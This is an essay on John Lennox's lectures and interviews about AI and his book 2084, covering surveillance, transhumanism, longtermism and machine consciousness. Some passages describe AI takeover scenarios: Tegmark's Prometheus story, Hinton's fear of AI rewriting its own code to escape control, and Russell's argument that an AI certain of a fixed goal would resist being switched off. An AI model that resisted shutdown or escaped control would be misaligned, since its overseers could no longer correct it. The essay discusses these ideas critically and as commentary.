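# John Lennox's lectures, interviews and podcasts on artificial intelligence and 2084

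## The book 2084 and the first talks, 2020 to 2022

John Lennox is an emeritus professor of mathematics at the University of Oxford and a Christian apologist. He grew up in Armagh, in Northern Ireland, studied mathematics at Cambridge, where he attended some of C.S. Lewis's last lectures, and worked for many years in Cardiff before moving to Oxford. He has written more than 70 mathematical papers. Outside mathematics, he is known mostly for his debates with atheists, including the biologist Richard Dawkins, the journalist Christopher Hitchens and the philosopher Peter Singer. His website lists him as president of the Oxford Centre for Christian Apologetics, a charity. He took up artificial intelligence (AI) later than most of his subjects. In his lecture *2084*, he says that he has never designed a machine-learning system, and that nobody needs to have done so to discuss what such systems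 imply.

Lennox took up the subject because the organisers of a London conference of Christian leaders asked him for a talk on AI. He refused, telling them they had the wrong person, as he recalled by video link to an audience at The Master's University in California. They explained that they wanted the biblical view of what a human being is, in the light of AI. In Mind Matters' *Why Oxford's John Lennox Wrote a Book on AI Promises and Threats*, he described the talk as a lecture connected with Genesis, the book of the Bible which teaches that God made humans in his own image. Lennox bases human worth on that teaching, and he traces the conviction to his father, a shopkeeper who hired both Protestants and Catholics in a violently divided town. Bombers attacked the shop because of his hiring and nearly killed Lennox's brother.

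The lecture grew into *2084: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, published in 2020. The Oxford chemist Peter Atkins, an atheist, suggested the title, after George Orwell's *1984*, while he and Lennox were travelling by car to debate each other. Lennox accepted it immediately. A revised edition, *2084 and the AI Revolution*, followed in 2024. *God, AI and the end of history*, an interview for the International Christian Medical and Dental Association (ICMDA), takes its title from Lennox's later book on Revelation, the last book of the Bible.

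### The interviews

The book appeared during the first pandemic lockdowns, so Lennox promoted it from home. In July 2020 he estimated that he had given over 100 interviews in a few months, on this book and others. When he spoke to The Master's University some time later, the count had passed 350.

One of the earliest interviews was Mind Matters' *Exclusive!: John Lennox Answers Our Questions About AI in 2084*, published on the book's American release day in June 2020. Mind Matters is the news site of the Walter Bradley Center, whose writers doubt that machines can match human minds. It asked Lennox whether the real problem in China was that powerful people would use AI to control everyone else, rather than that machines would outsmart us. Lennox agreed that such control was the much greater danger, because the technology for it already worked. His argument about surveillance depends on this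 point.

Frank Turek, an apologist with a programme on American Family Radio, interviewed Lennox for an hour in CrossExamined's *2084 with Dr. John Lennox* (2020), broadcast on 17 July. Turek turned the conversation to morality without God and biblical prophecy. In September, Christopher Reese asked Lennox in the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today* where improving human beings becomes wrong. Lennox accepted glasses, hearing aids and artificial limbs, but objected to changes to the germ line, the genes that pass to all later generations. On 12 November, Apologetics Canada released The AC Podcast's *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2020), in which the host, introduced as Andy, discussed how a person's worldview shapes the use of technology.

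The Australian historian John Dickson interviewed Lennox over two episodes, starting with Undeceptions' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 29 November. In the second, Undeceptions' *Homo Deus*, he raised the complaint that religious scruples only slow progress. Lennox replied that one must first define progress, and that Galileo, Kepler and Newton all believed in God. His reply answers a charge about the history of science but leaves open whether moral objections today might delay something useful. Lennox would probably consider such a delay justified.

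In February 2021 Robert J. Marks, director of the Walter Bradley Center, interviewed Lennox for the centre's podcast, and they discussed consciousness and immortality in more depth than the other talks did. On 18 February Lennox spoke to Christian doctors and dentists in ICMDA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2021), chaired by Peter Saunders. The announcement added healthcare to the list of things that might change by 2084.

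Lennox gave two longer interviews in 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impacts on Humanity*, Joel Woodruff, president of the C.S. Lewis Institute, asked him about Orwell and Aldous Huxley. At the end, Lennox advised parents to put their phones away at meals. John Anderson, a former deputy prime minister of Australia and the most political of the hosts, came to Oxford to record an interview for his *Conversations*. Anderson began with the pandemic slogan "trust the science" and the decline of belief in Britain, then drew out Lennox's most detailed account of surveillance. Turek, Woodruff and Anderson all accepted what Lennox told them about China, and Anderson added an estimate of 400 million closed-circuit cameras.

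The Anderson episode came out on 5 August 2022, according to the listing for John Anderson: Conversations (2022), but the two men recorded it in the spring. Lennox remarks that it is just after Easter, and both refer to the war in Ukraine. Easter fell on 17 April that year, so late April is the most likely date. The institute gives 10 June 2022 as the recording date of the Woodruff interview, but Lennox speaks in it of talking "at Eastertime", so the June date may belong to a later stage of production.

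The *2084* lecture circulates online as an undated transcript. At the end, Lennox promises to discuss the novelist Dan Brown "in our next session", so the lecture is part of a series. The title of the opening session of his *2084* series for the publisher Zondervan, "Mapping Out the Territory", fits the lecture. University of Lancashire's *2084 Video Study*, a shop listing, dates the DVD to 8 September 2020. The lecture is therefore more than two years older than ChatGPT, and its remarks on what AI can do refer to the systems of that time.

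### One X-ray against a million

Nearly every interview starts with Lennox's distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses "narrow AI" to mean a system that does one task that normally requires human intelligence. AGI would do everything a human mind can do, but better and faster.

His standard example of the first kind comes from medicine. He described to Turek a database of a million X-rays of people with various lung diseases, each labelled with the disease by the world's best doctors. A hospital then X-rays Lennox's own chest. An algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for a computer, compares his X-ray with the million, finds the closest match and within seconds reports which disease he probably has. He argues that the machine only simulates a doctor's cleverness, and that the real cleverness belongs to the doctors who labelled the X-rays and the engineers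 and programmers who built the system. He likes to quote the title of a 1985 talk by Joseph McRae Mellichamp of Alabama, "The Artificial in Artificial Intelligence is Real".

The details vary between tellings. In the lecture, the number of X-rays is "many thousands" rather than a million. Lennox tells Turek that the machine beats the best doctors, but tells Anderson that it beats the local hospital. The most careful version is in Bible Gateway's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, where the machine beats the best doctors "in some cases".

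A larger problem is that the example describes a search for the closest picture, which most modern image systems do not perform. During training, they adjust many internal numbers until their answers match the doctors' labels, and they then use only those numbers to assess a new X-ray. Lennox's lecture distinguishes older programs, in which people wrote out the solution, from newer ones that learn it, and he grants that developers of the newer kind often cannot tell how the system reached its conclusion. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance to Anderson that the machine is "only doing what it's programmed to do", because programmers write the training procedure but not the rule that picks out the tumour. The X-ray example still supports his point about where the knowledge comes from, since doctors supplied every label. That point applies less well to the Go-playing software he mentions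 in the same lecture, which came to play better than the people who made it.

In these years Lennox regarded AGI as largely speculative. He described two routes to it. One was to enhance existing people with drugs, implants and genetic engineering, which is the programme of transhumanism and of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*. The other was to build a mind on silicon. He conceded to Anderson that engineers might at first assemble AGI out of many narrow systems. He told Marks that a superintelligence better than humans at everything was very unlikely, because nobody knows what consciousness is. It amused him that forecasters always put the arrival of AGI 30 to 50 years away. Later interviewers would ask whether chatbots were still narrow AI, but in 2020 the distinction between narrow AI and AGI let him set the science fiction aside and turn to what he thought more urgent.

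### The knife

When his host at The Master's University asked whether Christians should do AI research at all, Lennox compared AI to a sharp knife. A surgeon can use it to operate and a murderer can use it to kill, so what matters is the ethics of the person holding it. He also used the comparison when speaking with Reese, Dickson, Woodruff and Simon Smart of the Centre for Public Christianity. He means it partly as encouragement, and urges scientifically gifted young Christians to go into the field. His example is Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a Christian whose work on seizures in children he calls marvellous. He tends to embellish the story, telling Reese that Picard uses facial recognition to spot the signs of a coming seizure and prevent it. Picard's well-known device is a smartwatch that detects seizures from signals at the wrist.

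The knife comparison suits the X-ray machine well enough but surveillance less well. An unused knife does nothing, whereas the phones and cameras that worry Lennox gather information all day, whoever ends up using it. He adds that technology develops much faster than the ethics needed to govern it, which the comparison doesn't cover.

### From the football crowd to Xinjiang

Lennox's argument about surveillance builds on the X-ray example and concerns technology that does not need AGI. He told Reese that if the million lung X-rays are replaced with millions of photographs of faces, each with a name and other information attached, the same kind of matching identifies a person in the street. He told Anderson that cameras in China can now recognise people from behind by their gait.

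Lennox readily accepts that AI surveillance can help police pick out a violent man in a football crowd or a terrorist at a border. But an autocratic state can use the same technology to control a population, so people must decide how much privacy to give up for security. His main example is Xinjiang, the region of western China that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He told Anderson that police stop Uyghurs every few hundred metres and make them hand over their phones, that codes outside each house record how many people live there, and that the authorities hold "way over a million" in re-education centres based on what AI systems have detected.

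Lennox also described the social credit system used elsewhere in China. In his example, two people each start with 300 points. They lose points if they forget to put the rubbish out or mix with someone of doubtful political loyalty, and gain points by paying their debts on time. When their total drops, they cannot enter a favourite restaurant, win a promotion, travel or hold a credit card. He was amazed that many Chinese people liked the system and compared their scores. He also presented it to Turek and Marks as a foretaste of Revelation, in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of a tyrant.

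Lennox then tells his listeners that Western countries have all the same technology and lack only a central authority that controls it. He credits the point to a Chinese writer in *Time*, or possibly *Newsweek*, and told Turek that the day after reading it he heard a senior British police officer call for exactly such powers. Companies also collect and sell data on what people do on their phones, which the scholar Shoshana Zuboff named surveillance capitalism. (Lennox places Zuboff at MIT in two interviews, but correctly placed her at Harvard when speaking to Woodruff.) People carry these trackers voluntarily, and he fears they will realize what is happening too late to escape. He wondered aloud to Dickson whether governments' intrusive uses of AI might already be "completely unstoppable".

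Lennox objects to all this on theological as well as political grounds. He told Reese that privacy is a space God has given people to function in. In Third Space's *How will artificial Intelligence affect the future of humanity?*, the host asked him how the God of Psalm 139, from whom nobody can flee, differs from Big Brother. The question is strong because a believer in an all-seeing God cannot hold that being watched is wrong in itself. Lennox's objection therefore has to rest on coercion, where his case is stronger. He complained to Reese that the state makes people do what it requires instead of what their consciences tell them.

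### What social credit does

The research largely supports Lennox on Xinjiang. ChinaFile's *In the Camps* presents the work of Darren Byler, who studied the region for a decade, read thousands of government documents and interviewed detainees and camp workers. It puts the number detained at about one million and describes millions of others in the region as living under unprecedented technological surveillance. The New York Review of Books also describes surveillance as central to how the state decides whom to detain.

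Lennox's account of social credit is poorly supported. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), published before his book, reported that China had no unified national score and that the data behind the evaluations included neither facial recognition nor AI. Numerical scores existed only in limited city experiments. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from MERICS, a German institute for China studies, found that an all-encompassing score had never been part of the plan. Officials were building files on whether people and firms obeyed the law, and the pilot schemes that used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law required had either ended or become voluntary. MERICS updated that finding on 9 May 2022, within weeks of the conversation in which Lennox told Anderson about the 300 points.

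Much of the system concerns companies. USCC (2020), a report for the US Congress's commission on China, says that people kept mistaking the scoring of firms for the system's main purpose. Guidance from the law firm CMS, current to April 2026, describes separate company ratings for matters such as tax, customs and the environment.

Lennox's account had some basis in fact. Chinese courts do bar people from flights and fast trains, but they use a blacklist of people who defy judgments, mostly over debts, rather than a points score. Local scoring also exists. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford brief on a 2024 paper by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, describes a system that watches government employees more closely than ordinary citizens and gives rural residents more penalties and fewer chances of reward. Lennox never mentions this unfairness. He was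 right that many Chinese people approve, as *Global AI Ethics* found the public generally favourable. His mistake was to treat city experiments, court blacklists and police cameras as a single system and to tell audiences that it was already running. As late as November 2026, IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reported a Chinese legal scholar's warning about what would happen if the government brought AI into the system.

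China's surveillance is still real, as MERICS's *China's social credit score* stresses, but Lennox's warning to the West should rest on a different example. He treats central control as the one missing piece, which a government could add at any time. The Chinese state has been trying to add it to social credit for years, and MERICS found that its agencies still struggled to share their data. Xinjiang is a better precedent for his fear, because the authorities there did combine cameras, phone checks and detention, against one minority in one region.

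## The 2023 lecture at the Lanier Theological Library

On the evening of 21 October 2023, Lennox gave a lecture at the Lanier Theological Library in Houston that is the fullest spoken statement of his case on AI. The library's page lists the date and the title, "AI and the Future of Humanity". Lennox repeated his warning about Xinjiang, but surveillance was by then one part of a much longer argument. A third-party site posted the transcript two months later with faulty speaker labels, and a few remarks attributed to Lennox probably came from his host.

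ChatGPT had come out since the earlier interviews, and experts were disagreeing in public about how dangerous AI was. Lennox quoted two of them near the start. A well-known developer of web software thought that AI had no goals and would no more come alive than a toaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google to speak freely, feared that AI systems might escape control by rewriting their own code. Lennox agreed with the developer about what machines are, and told the audience that AI only simulates intelligence, but he also took Hinton's fear seriously. These positions are compatible because a machine could do damage without having an inner life.

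### Harari's two aims

After briefly covering narrow AI, Lennox turned to AGI and the people who want it. He began with Harari, who predicts in *Homo Deus* that humans will pursue two large projects this century. The first is to defeat death, which Harari considers a technical problem and therefore one with a technical solution. People could still die, but death would no longer be inevitable. The second is to make people happier by changing their biochemistry and re-engineering their bodies and minds to enjoy lasting pleasure. The book's title refers to the idea that humans who achieved both would have upgraded themselves into gods.

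Lennox introduced the re-engineering as what "needs to be done according to Harari". But in the lines he read out, Harari only predicts what humankind will aim at, which does not mean he shares that aim. Lennox's criticism applies better to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, whose definition of transhumanism Lennox also quoted. It affirms that fundamentally improving the human condition is both possible and desirable. Lennox regretted that much of the movement came from his own university.

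Lennox's main objection to redesigning humans is that God made them in his own image, so redesigning them is a rebellion against God. That will persuade only people who accept Genesis. But he also quoted C.S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, from the 1940s, whose argument doesn't depend on religious belief. Lewis held that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. If one generation learns to redesign the next, a few hundred people will decide, without consulting them, what billions of others are like.

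Someone in the audience later asked whether it was against God's will to modify genes to remove imperfections caused by sin. Lennox replied that re-engineering God's specification produces a "subhuman" artefact rather than a human being. He didn't say whether curing an inherited disease would count. His answer is hard to reconcile with the belief he took from his father that every human being has worth as God's image, because a child with edited genes would presumably still be somebody's child and have that worth.

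### The passage about global poverty

Lennox called longtermism a "fearful term". To show why, he read out a passage that he attributed to Bostrom. It ranks reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity is wiped out or its prospects permanently ruined) as priority number one, two, three and four. It also warns against frittering away resources on feel-good projects such as relieving global poverty and reducing animal suffering. Lennox took this as a complete denial of the command to love your neighbour. He said rich people would neglect the poorer two-thirds of the world and pour their money into Western brains who might create transhuman beings.

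Bostrom wrote only part of the passage. The four priorities come from his *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", meaning people who think the right action is whatever produces the most total well-being. Lennox's version omits those words. The rest matches, almost word for word, a sentence in *Against longtermism*, an essay by Phil Torres, a former longtermist who now thinks the view may be the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. Torres quotes only "fritter … away" and "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" from Bostrom, and gives the examples of poverty and animal suffering in his own words. The inner quotation marks disappeared somewhere between the essay and the lecture, so Torres's summary of Bostrom's view was presented as Bostrom's own statement.

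Bostrom supposes that our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ ordinary biological humans, which makes 10²³ people. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. He concludes that utilitarians should still choose safety over speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay lasts for decades at most, so the chance of never settling them matters far more than the date of arrival. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckons that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This argument is hard to recognise in Lennox's account, in which the money goes to whoever can build the new beings. The figure of ten trillion also doesn't depend on cyborgs.

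The same paper considers people who care mainly about those who are alive now or will exist anyway. Bostrom says that if nobody alive today is likely to live long enough to benefit from space colonization, such people should put extinction in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. In that case, he says, they have no easy answer about where to direct their efforts.

Even with that correction, Lennox's complaint is partly right. For anyone who adds up well-being as Bostrom's standard utilitarian does, existential risk vastly outweighs poverty. Even Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom, though he argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*, avoid them. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that the case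 for longtermism holds even if one gives priority to the worse off, and that people who reject utilitarianism should accept it too. Other long-term thinkers have dropped Bostrom's ranking. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that existential risk shouldn't be the sole priority, because people can influence the distant future in many other ways.

Longtermists reply to the charge about neighbours that a person's worth doesn't depend on when they are born, and that preventing a nuclear war or an engineered plague also protects people alive today. The disagreement is over whether people who may never exist can have claims on us that compete with those of the living poor. Lennox assumed without argument that they can't. Alice Crary shares his suspicion of longtermism but attacks it from secular philosophy in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Like Lennox, Mollie Gleiberman links the movement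 to transhumanism. *Effective Altruism* describes effective altruism, the charitable movement that produced longtermism, as a Trojan horse for transhumanist aims.

### Russell's three principles

Lennox then discussed the threats that worry most people, beginning with an AI takeover and mass unemployment. People at a seminar in sub-Saharan Africa had told him they lacked the educational infrastructure to follow advice to retrain. On takeover, he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought the real risk was competence rather than malice. A superintelligent machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

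As a possible answer, Lennox offered three principles from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. An AI system should have no goal except to realise human goals, should remain uncertain about what those goals are so that it has to keep asking, and should learn about them by constantly observing how people behave. The uncertainty matters most. It gives the machine a reason to let a person switch it off, since that person may know something about the goal that the machine doesn't. A machine that is sure of a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it would fail to reach the goal if it were switched off.

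Lennox described these as principles for governments to follow, although they are instructions for engineers, which a government could at most enforce. He wondered how far anyone could put them into practice, and said they led to deep ethical problems that the audience could ask him about later, but nobody did. One such problem follows from his own view that people are the source of the trouble. Alignment in Russell's sense would make a machine obedient to people, but a machine that learned what we want by watching us would also learn our greed and cruelty. It would have no independent sense of right and wrong to correct them. Lennox had just quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that neither current AI nor any AI we can reasonably foresee has such a sense.

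### The bracelet and the beast

The lecture's central comparison starts with the physicist Max Tegmark. The transcript places him at Princeton, but he works at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' profile *Max Tegmark*. Lennox picked out three of the dozen or so futures in Tegmark's book. In one, an AI becomes a protector god that hides well enough for many people to doubt it exists. In another, AI gets rid of humanity and perhaps keeps a few people in a zoo.

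Lennox spent longest on the story of the Omegas, a team that builds an AI called Prometheus. In *The Last Invention of Man*, published in Nautilus, Tegmark describes them launching it one Friday morning on computers with no internet connection. The Omegas set it to work on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, double their money every eight hours at first, and take control of the world over many years. Lennox then told his audience that economic control was a major feature of Prometheus. Everyone could be made to wear a security bracelet that uploads their location, health and conversations, and injects a lethal toxin if they try to remove it.

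Tegmark (2017) introduces the bracelet in *Life 3.0* after the story of the takeover, when he asks what would follow if the head of the Omegas had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's. The bracelet kills people who tamper with it and punishes lesser offences with electric shocks, pain or paralysis. It does not control what anyone buys or sells, and the phrase "economic control" in that passage is Lennox's addition. Tegmark also asks readers to take these scenarios "with a grain of salt", because they mainly show how little anyone knows about what will happen.

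Lennox compared all this with Revelation 13. A beast rises from the sea and the whole earth worships it. A second beast deceives people into making an image of the first, and gives the image breath, so that it speaks and has those who refuse to worship it killed. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. Lennox called this "almost identical" to Tegmark's project. The two really are alike in that a single power rules the world, people carry its device or mark on their bodies, and something people have made kills the disobedient. But only Revelation has the ban on trade, and people can wear Tegmark's bracelet without having to worship anything.

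Lennox also argued that anyone who takes Tegmark seriously should consider Revelation, which he said has "far more credibility" because there are arguments for its truth. Those are his general arguments for Christianity, and the comparison with Tegmark adds nothing to them. A simpler explanation of the resemblance is that Tegmark and Revelation both describe tyranny, and two accounts of absolute power will have features in common even if neither predicts anything. Tegmark had Hitler and Stalin in mind, and Lennox himself reminded the audience that the Caesars claimed to be gods and killed Christians who wouldn't bow to them.

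Lennox told listeners who might dismiss Revelation as symbolism that symbols stand for realities, as he had learned from Lewis. He added that Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians describes the same figure in plain prose, as a "man of lawlessness" who proclaims himself God. He left open whether the speaking image would be an AGI or something more sinister.

He was more careful in Premier Unbelievable?'s *God, AI and the Search for Meaning* (2025), where he told the host, Roger Bolton, "I'm not saying this is that", and warned against being too dogmatic about details. He was suggesting a parallel for people to think about. But he still embellished his description of the bracelet, saying it could kill anyone whose thoughts the government disliked.

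The other guest, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke of the University of Toronto, had good reason to distrust Revelation. He grew up in a fundamentalist home, and at the age of ten he came back to an empty house and was convinced that God had taken everyone else to heaven. (Lennox had the same fright at the same age, and told his dog that the two of them were the only ones left.) Vervaeke nevertheless thought that stories like Revelation survive because they make people notice patterns they have been ignoring. He said that much biblical prophecy tells people something about their own time, and that Revelation itself is addressed to the churches of its day. He was agnostic about whether it also predicts the future. This reading keeps everything useful in Lennox's comparison, including the warning about surveillance, except the forecast, which matters greatly to Lennox because he thinks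 the book's main subject is the return of Christ.

### "You are too late"

When people talk to him about Harari's hopes, Lennox tells them, "you are too late". He says that God solved the problem of death twenty centuries ago by raising Christ from the dead, and that the upgrade of humanity is also under way, in two stages. People who trust Christ receive new life now and become children of God, and when Christ returns, God will raise them with bodies that cannot decay. Lennox said that in transhumanism humans become gods by trusting technology, whereas in Christianity God became human.

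This argument offers transhumanists a rival hope, but it works only if the resurrection happened. It does not show that medicine cannot defeat ageing.

Lennox also said in Houston that transhumanists try to build utopia while bypassing the basic flaw in human beings, which is sin. In 2025 he told Premier Unbelievable? that the attempt to reach paradise without dealing with human evil was "absolutely ridiculous". He describes the flaw in religious terms and proposes a Christian remedy, forgiveness through the cross. But his diagnosis assumes only that people often do wrong and that longer lives and bigger brains won't stop them. An atheist could agree with that, and with Lewis about who would control the redesign, and still see no need for a saviour.

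Lennox himself thinks that ethics depends on worldview. That was the theme of *The quest for artificial general intelligence and the limits of science* (2024), an event at which the physicist Sverre Holm interviewed him. The University of Oslo announced it as drawing on *2084* and his earlier book *Can Science Explain Everything?*

### Treaties, clever people and careers

An audience member in Houston, whose transhumanist friends assumed that smarter people would make good decisions, asked for the odds that transhumanism could overcome sinful decision-makers. Lennox put the odds at zero. Someone, probably the host, then brought up Thomas Malthus, the economist who feared that feeding the poor would only produce more of them. Lennox agreed that such thinking had led to eugenics, and said that Oxford now dressed it up as effective altruism and longtermism. He recalled a member of the Academy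 of Sciences in Siberia who told him that the Soviets had thought they could get rid of God and still value human beings, and had discovered too late that they couldn't.

Some of what Vervaeke reported in 2025 supports Lennox's view of cleverness. He reported that intelligence correlates only weakly with rationality, at about 0.3, and that skill in arguing for moral positions does not predict moral behaviour. Greater intelligence might still improve some decisions, but it does not guarantee anything about what people will want.

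The host feared that if Western developers stopped or accepted limits, North Korea or a malicious billionaire would carry on and overtake them. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months, a demand quoted in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Lennox shared the fear and had no easy answer. He said bargains of the form "if you do this, I'll do that" work among roughly equal centres of power, because each side can help or hurt the other. Once one side has all the power, the weaker party has nothing to offer or threaten. Hitler signed treaties when he was politically weak and ignored them when he was strong. Lennox never said whether he supported the pause. His reasoning seems to favour an agreement made before anyone has a decisive lead, but it leaves open how the others would catch a government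 that cheated in secret. In 2025, Vervaeke was more hopeful about cooperation, citing experiments in which people who think as "we" do much better than people who trade tit for tat. Those results may not apply to hostile states.

Lennox blamed part of the difficulty on utilitarianism, and said that Hitler had thought killing the Jews would bring the greatest benefit to the greatest number. This is unfair to utilitarians, who count the victims' welfare equally with everyone else's. He made a stronger argument from Lewis's finding that religions and philosophies around the world share a version of the golden rule, which he took as a sign that everyone has a moral compass that lawmakers can work with.

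He therefore wanted the best people to write rules for AI, but insisted that rules were not enough. Business executives had told him that it is one thing to put an ethical mission statement on the boardroom wall and another to get it into the hearts of employees. In his view, education cannot close that gap but the gospel can, because it gives people the power to live by the ethics they already accept. This argument again depends on Christianity, and Lennox did not discuss how far a secular regulator might get with inspections and penalties.

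Lennox gave the same reason for wanting Christians in the industry. Asked about careers in AI, he told them to consider such jobs very carefully. He said they would most likely find work in narrow AI, where they could make ethical decisions and were unlikely to end up doing something they knew to be wrong. His best example was medicine, and he held up Rosalind Picard's seizure-detecting smartwatch as a model. But earlier that evening he had listed face recognition and autonomous weapons among the AI already in use, so an engineer who followed his advice to work on narrow systems could still end up building either.

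## Can a machine think? Conversations from 2023 to 2026

Lennox told his Houston audience that AI only simulates intelligence. He gave his reasons more fully in interviews, beginning with one for Samuel Marusca's podcast Practical Wisdom in 2023. (Marusca mentions Italy's ban on ChatGPT and a British white paper from the end of March, so they probably spoke in April.)

Lennox's argument starts from the claim, which he made to Premier Unbelievable? in 2025, that God created human beings with intelligence linked to consciousness. He reasons that engineers are unlikely to reproduce consciousness because nobody knows what it is, and that a machine without it can only imitate what intelligent people do. He had already called consciousness the "huge barrier" to superintelligent machines in Mind Matters News (2020). He takes consciousness to include awareness and qualia, the felt qualities of experience.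 In 2026 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that machines "do not understand the redness of red", as Christian Today reported. He often cites Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, as an expert who has given up on artificial consciousness and is content with simulation.

Our ignorance about consciousness supports a weaker conclusion than Lennox needs. If nobody knows what consciousness is, nobody can build it from a plan, but people do make things they don't understand. Parents produce conscious children without a theory of consciousness, and Lennox himself repeated to Marusca the worry that the designers of the latest AI systems don't really understand what they are doing. It is also hard to be sure that a machine lacks consciousness when nobody can say what it is missing. Lennox needs another reason, such as evidence that consciousness depends on living tissue,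 or a belief that only God can give it.

He also told Marusca that experts regard talk of conscious machines as nonsense. Hinton, an expert whose fears Lennox quoted in Houston, disagrees. *Why It's Critical*, a blog post by pastormiles, quotes Hinton defending the claim that the machines are conscious. He thinks our model of consciousness is as wrong as the old belief that God designed people, a comparison Lennox would reject. An article from OCCA, the apologetics centre where Lennox is president, is more cautious than Lennox. It gives reason to think that inner experience cannot be reduced to computation, but calls the question of whether AI could ever have such experience "deeply contested".

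### The Chinese room

Marusca asked Lennox about the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He finds the matching shapes in the book, follows the rules and passes out the symbols they call for. The answers are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle held that a computer is in the man's position, because it too handles symbols by rule without knowing what they mean. (In The Singju Post's *John Lennox Unlocks the Truth about AI, Consciousness, and God*, a transcript of the interview, Lennox has the instructions written in Chinese as well, which would leave the man unable to follow them. Searle's are in English.)

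Lennox used the story against Alan Turing's imitation game, which asks whether a machine's conversation can pass for a human's. If the man in the room can pass without understanding anything, passing doesn't prove understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle also drew a broader conclusion, that minds are not computer-like systems and must result from biological processes. That conclusion is awkward for Lennox because he believes in a God who thinks without a brain. He told Marusca that whether the brain is the same as the mind is a separate debate.

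The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's critics think this shows only that the man would be unaware of the understanding he was helping to produce. Both sides rely on intuitions about an impossible case, since nobody could memorise a rulebook good enough for every conversation.

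Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that large language models fatally undermine Searle's thought experiment. These models don't work like his rulebook. They turn each word into a long list of numbers, learned from how people use the word, so that words with related meanings get similar numbers. That looks more like a grasp of meaning than matching shapes does. A follower of Searle can still reply that numbers are symbols too, and that the model has never seen or tasted the things it writes about.

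### The word "neural"

Lennox complained to Marusca that the vocabulary of AI makes machines sound more human than they are. A neural network, he said, is a mathematical construct and "nothing like what we've got in our brain". Engineers borrowed the word because the two share a few features, such as connections, and the public then assumes that engineers have copied the brain. Marusca added that a human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, each with several thousand connections, and that a small child forms 700 new connections a second. Lennox thought that much of the hype about AGI came from people being "bamboozled by language", and he agreed with Rosalind Picard that today's AI is "no more alive than Microsoft Word".

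He is right that the word can mislead people. But a difference in machinery doesn't settle whether a machine thinks. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, whereas a computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything. The dispute is over whether thinking is more like flying or digestion, and the answer could differ between solving an equation and feeling pain.

Marusca then brought up the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argues that small children learn to produce rich, grammatical sentences from very little input, whereas ChatGPT needs vast amounts of text. Lennox sympathised and said that ChatGPT has no understanding of what it puts out, since it makes things up when it has no answer. Neither point is decisive, because people also bluff and a slow learner may still come to understand a subject well. Lennox added that the latest version was impressive "when it doesn't have to be creative",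 and expected it to be very useful for sports reports and school essays.

### Gödel and Penrose

Lennox's most ambitious argument comes from his own field, mathematics. Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician who won a Nobel Prize in physics, holds that human minds can do things no algorithm can, and Lennox told Marusca that he found this view persuasive. If Penrose is right, better programming will never enable a machine to do everything a human mind can.

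Penrose relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, exact enough that a machine could check each step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against concluding that some truths are beyond all proof. The result always concerns a particular system, and another system can prove a statement that the first cannot, if only by adopting it as an axiom.

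Gödel's proof constructs an example for a system S. It is a sentence of arithmetic, G, which in effect means "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G. That is what G means, so G is true.

The philosopher J.R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* goes through his steps. A computer that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its output matches what some formal system S can prove, and it will never produce G. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so the person's mind is not that computer. Adding G to the computer's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged computer has a new sentence that it cannot prove. Penrose revived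 the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and also inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. Lennox told Marusca that this might be so and that nobody knows.

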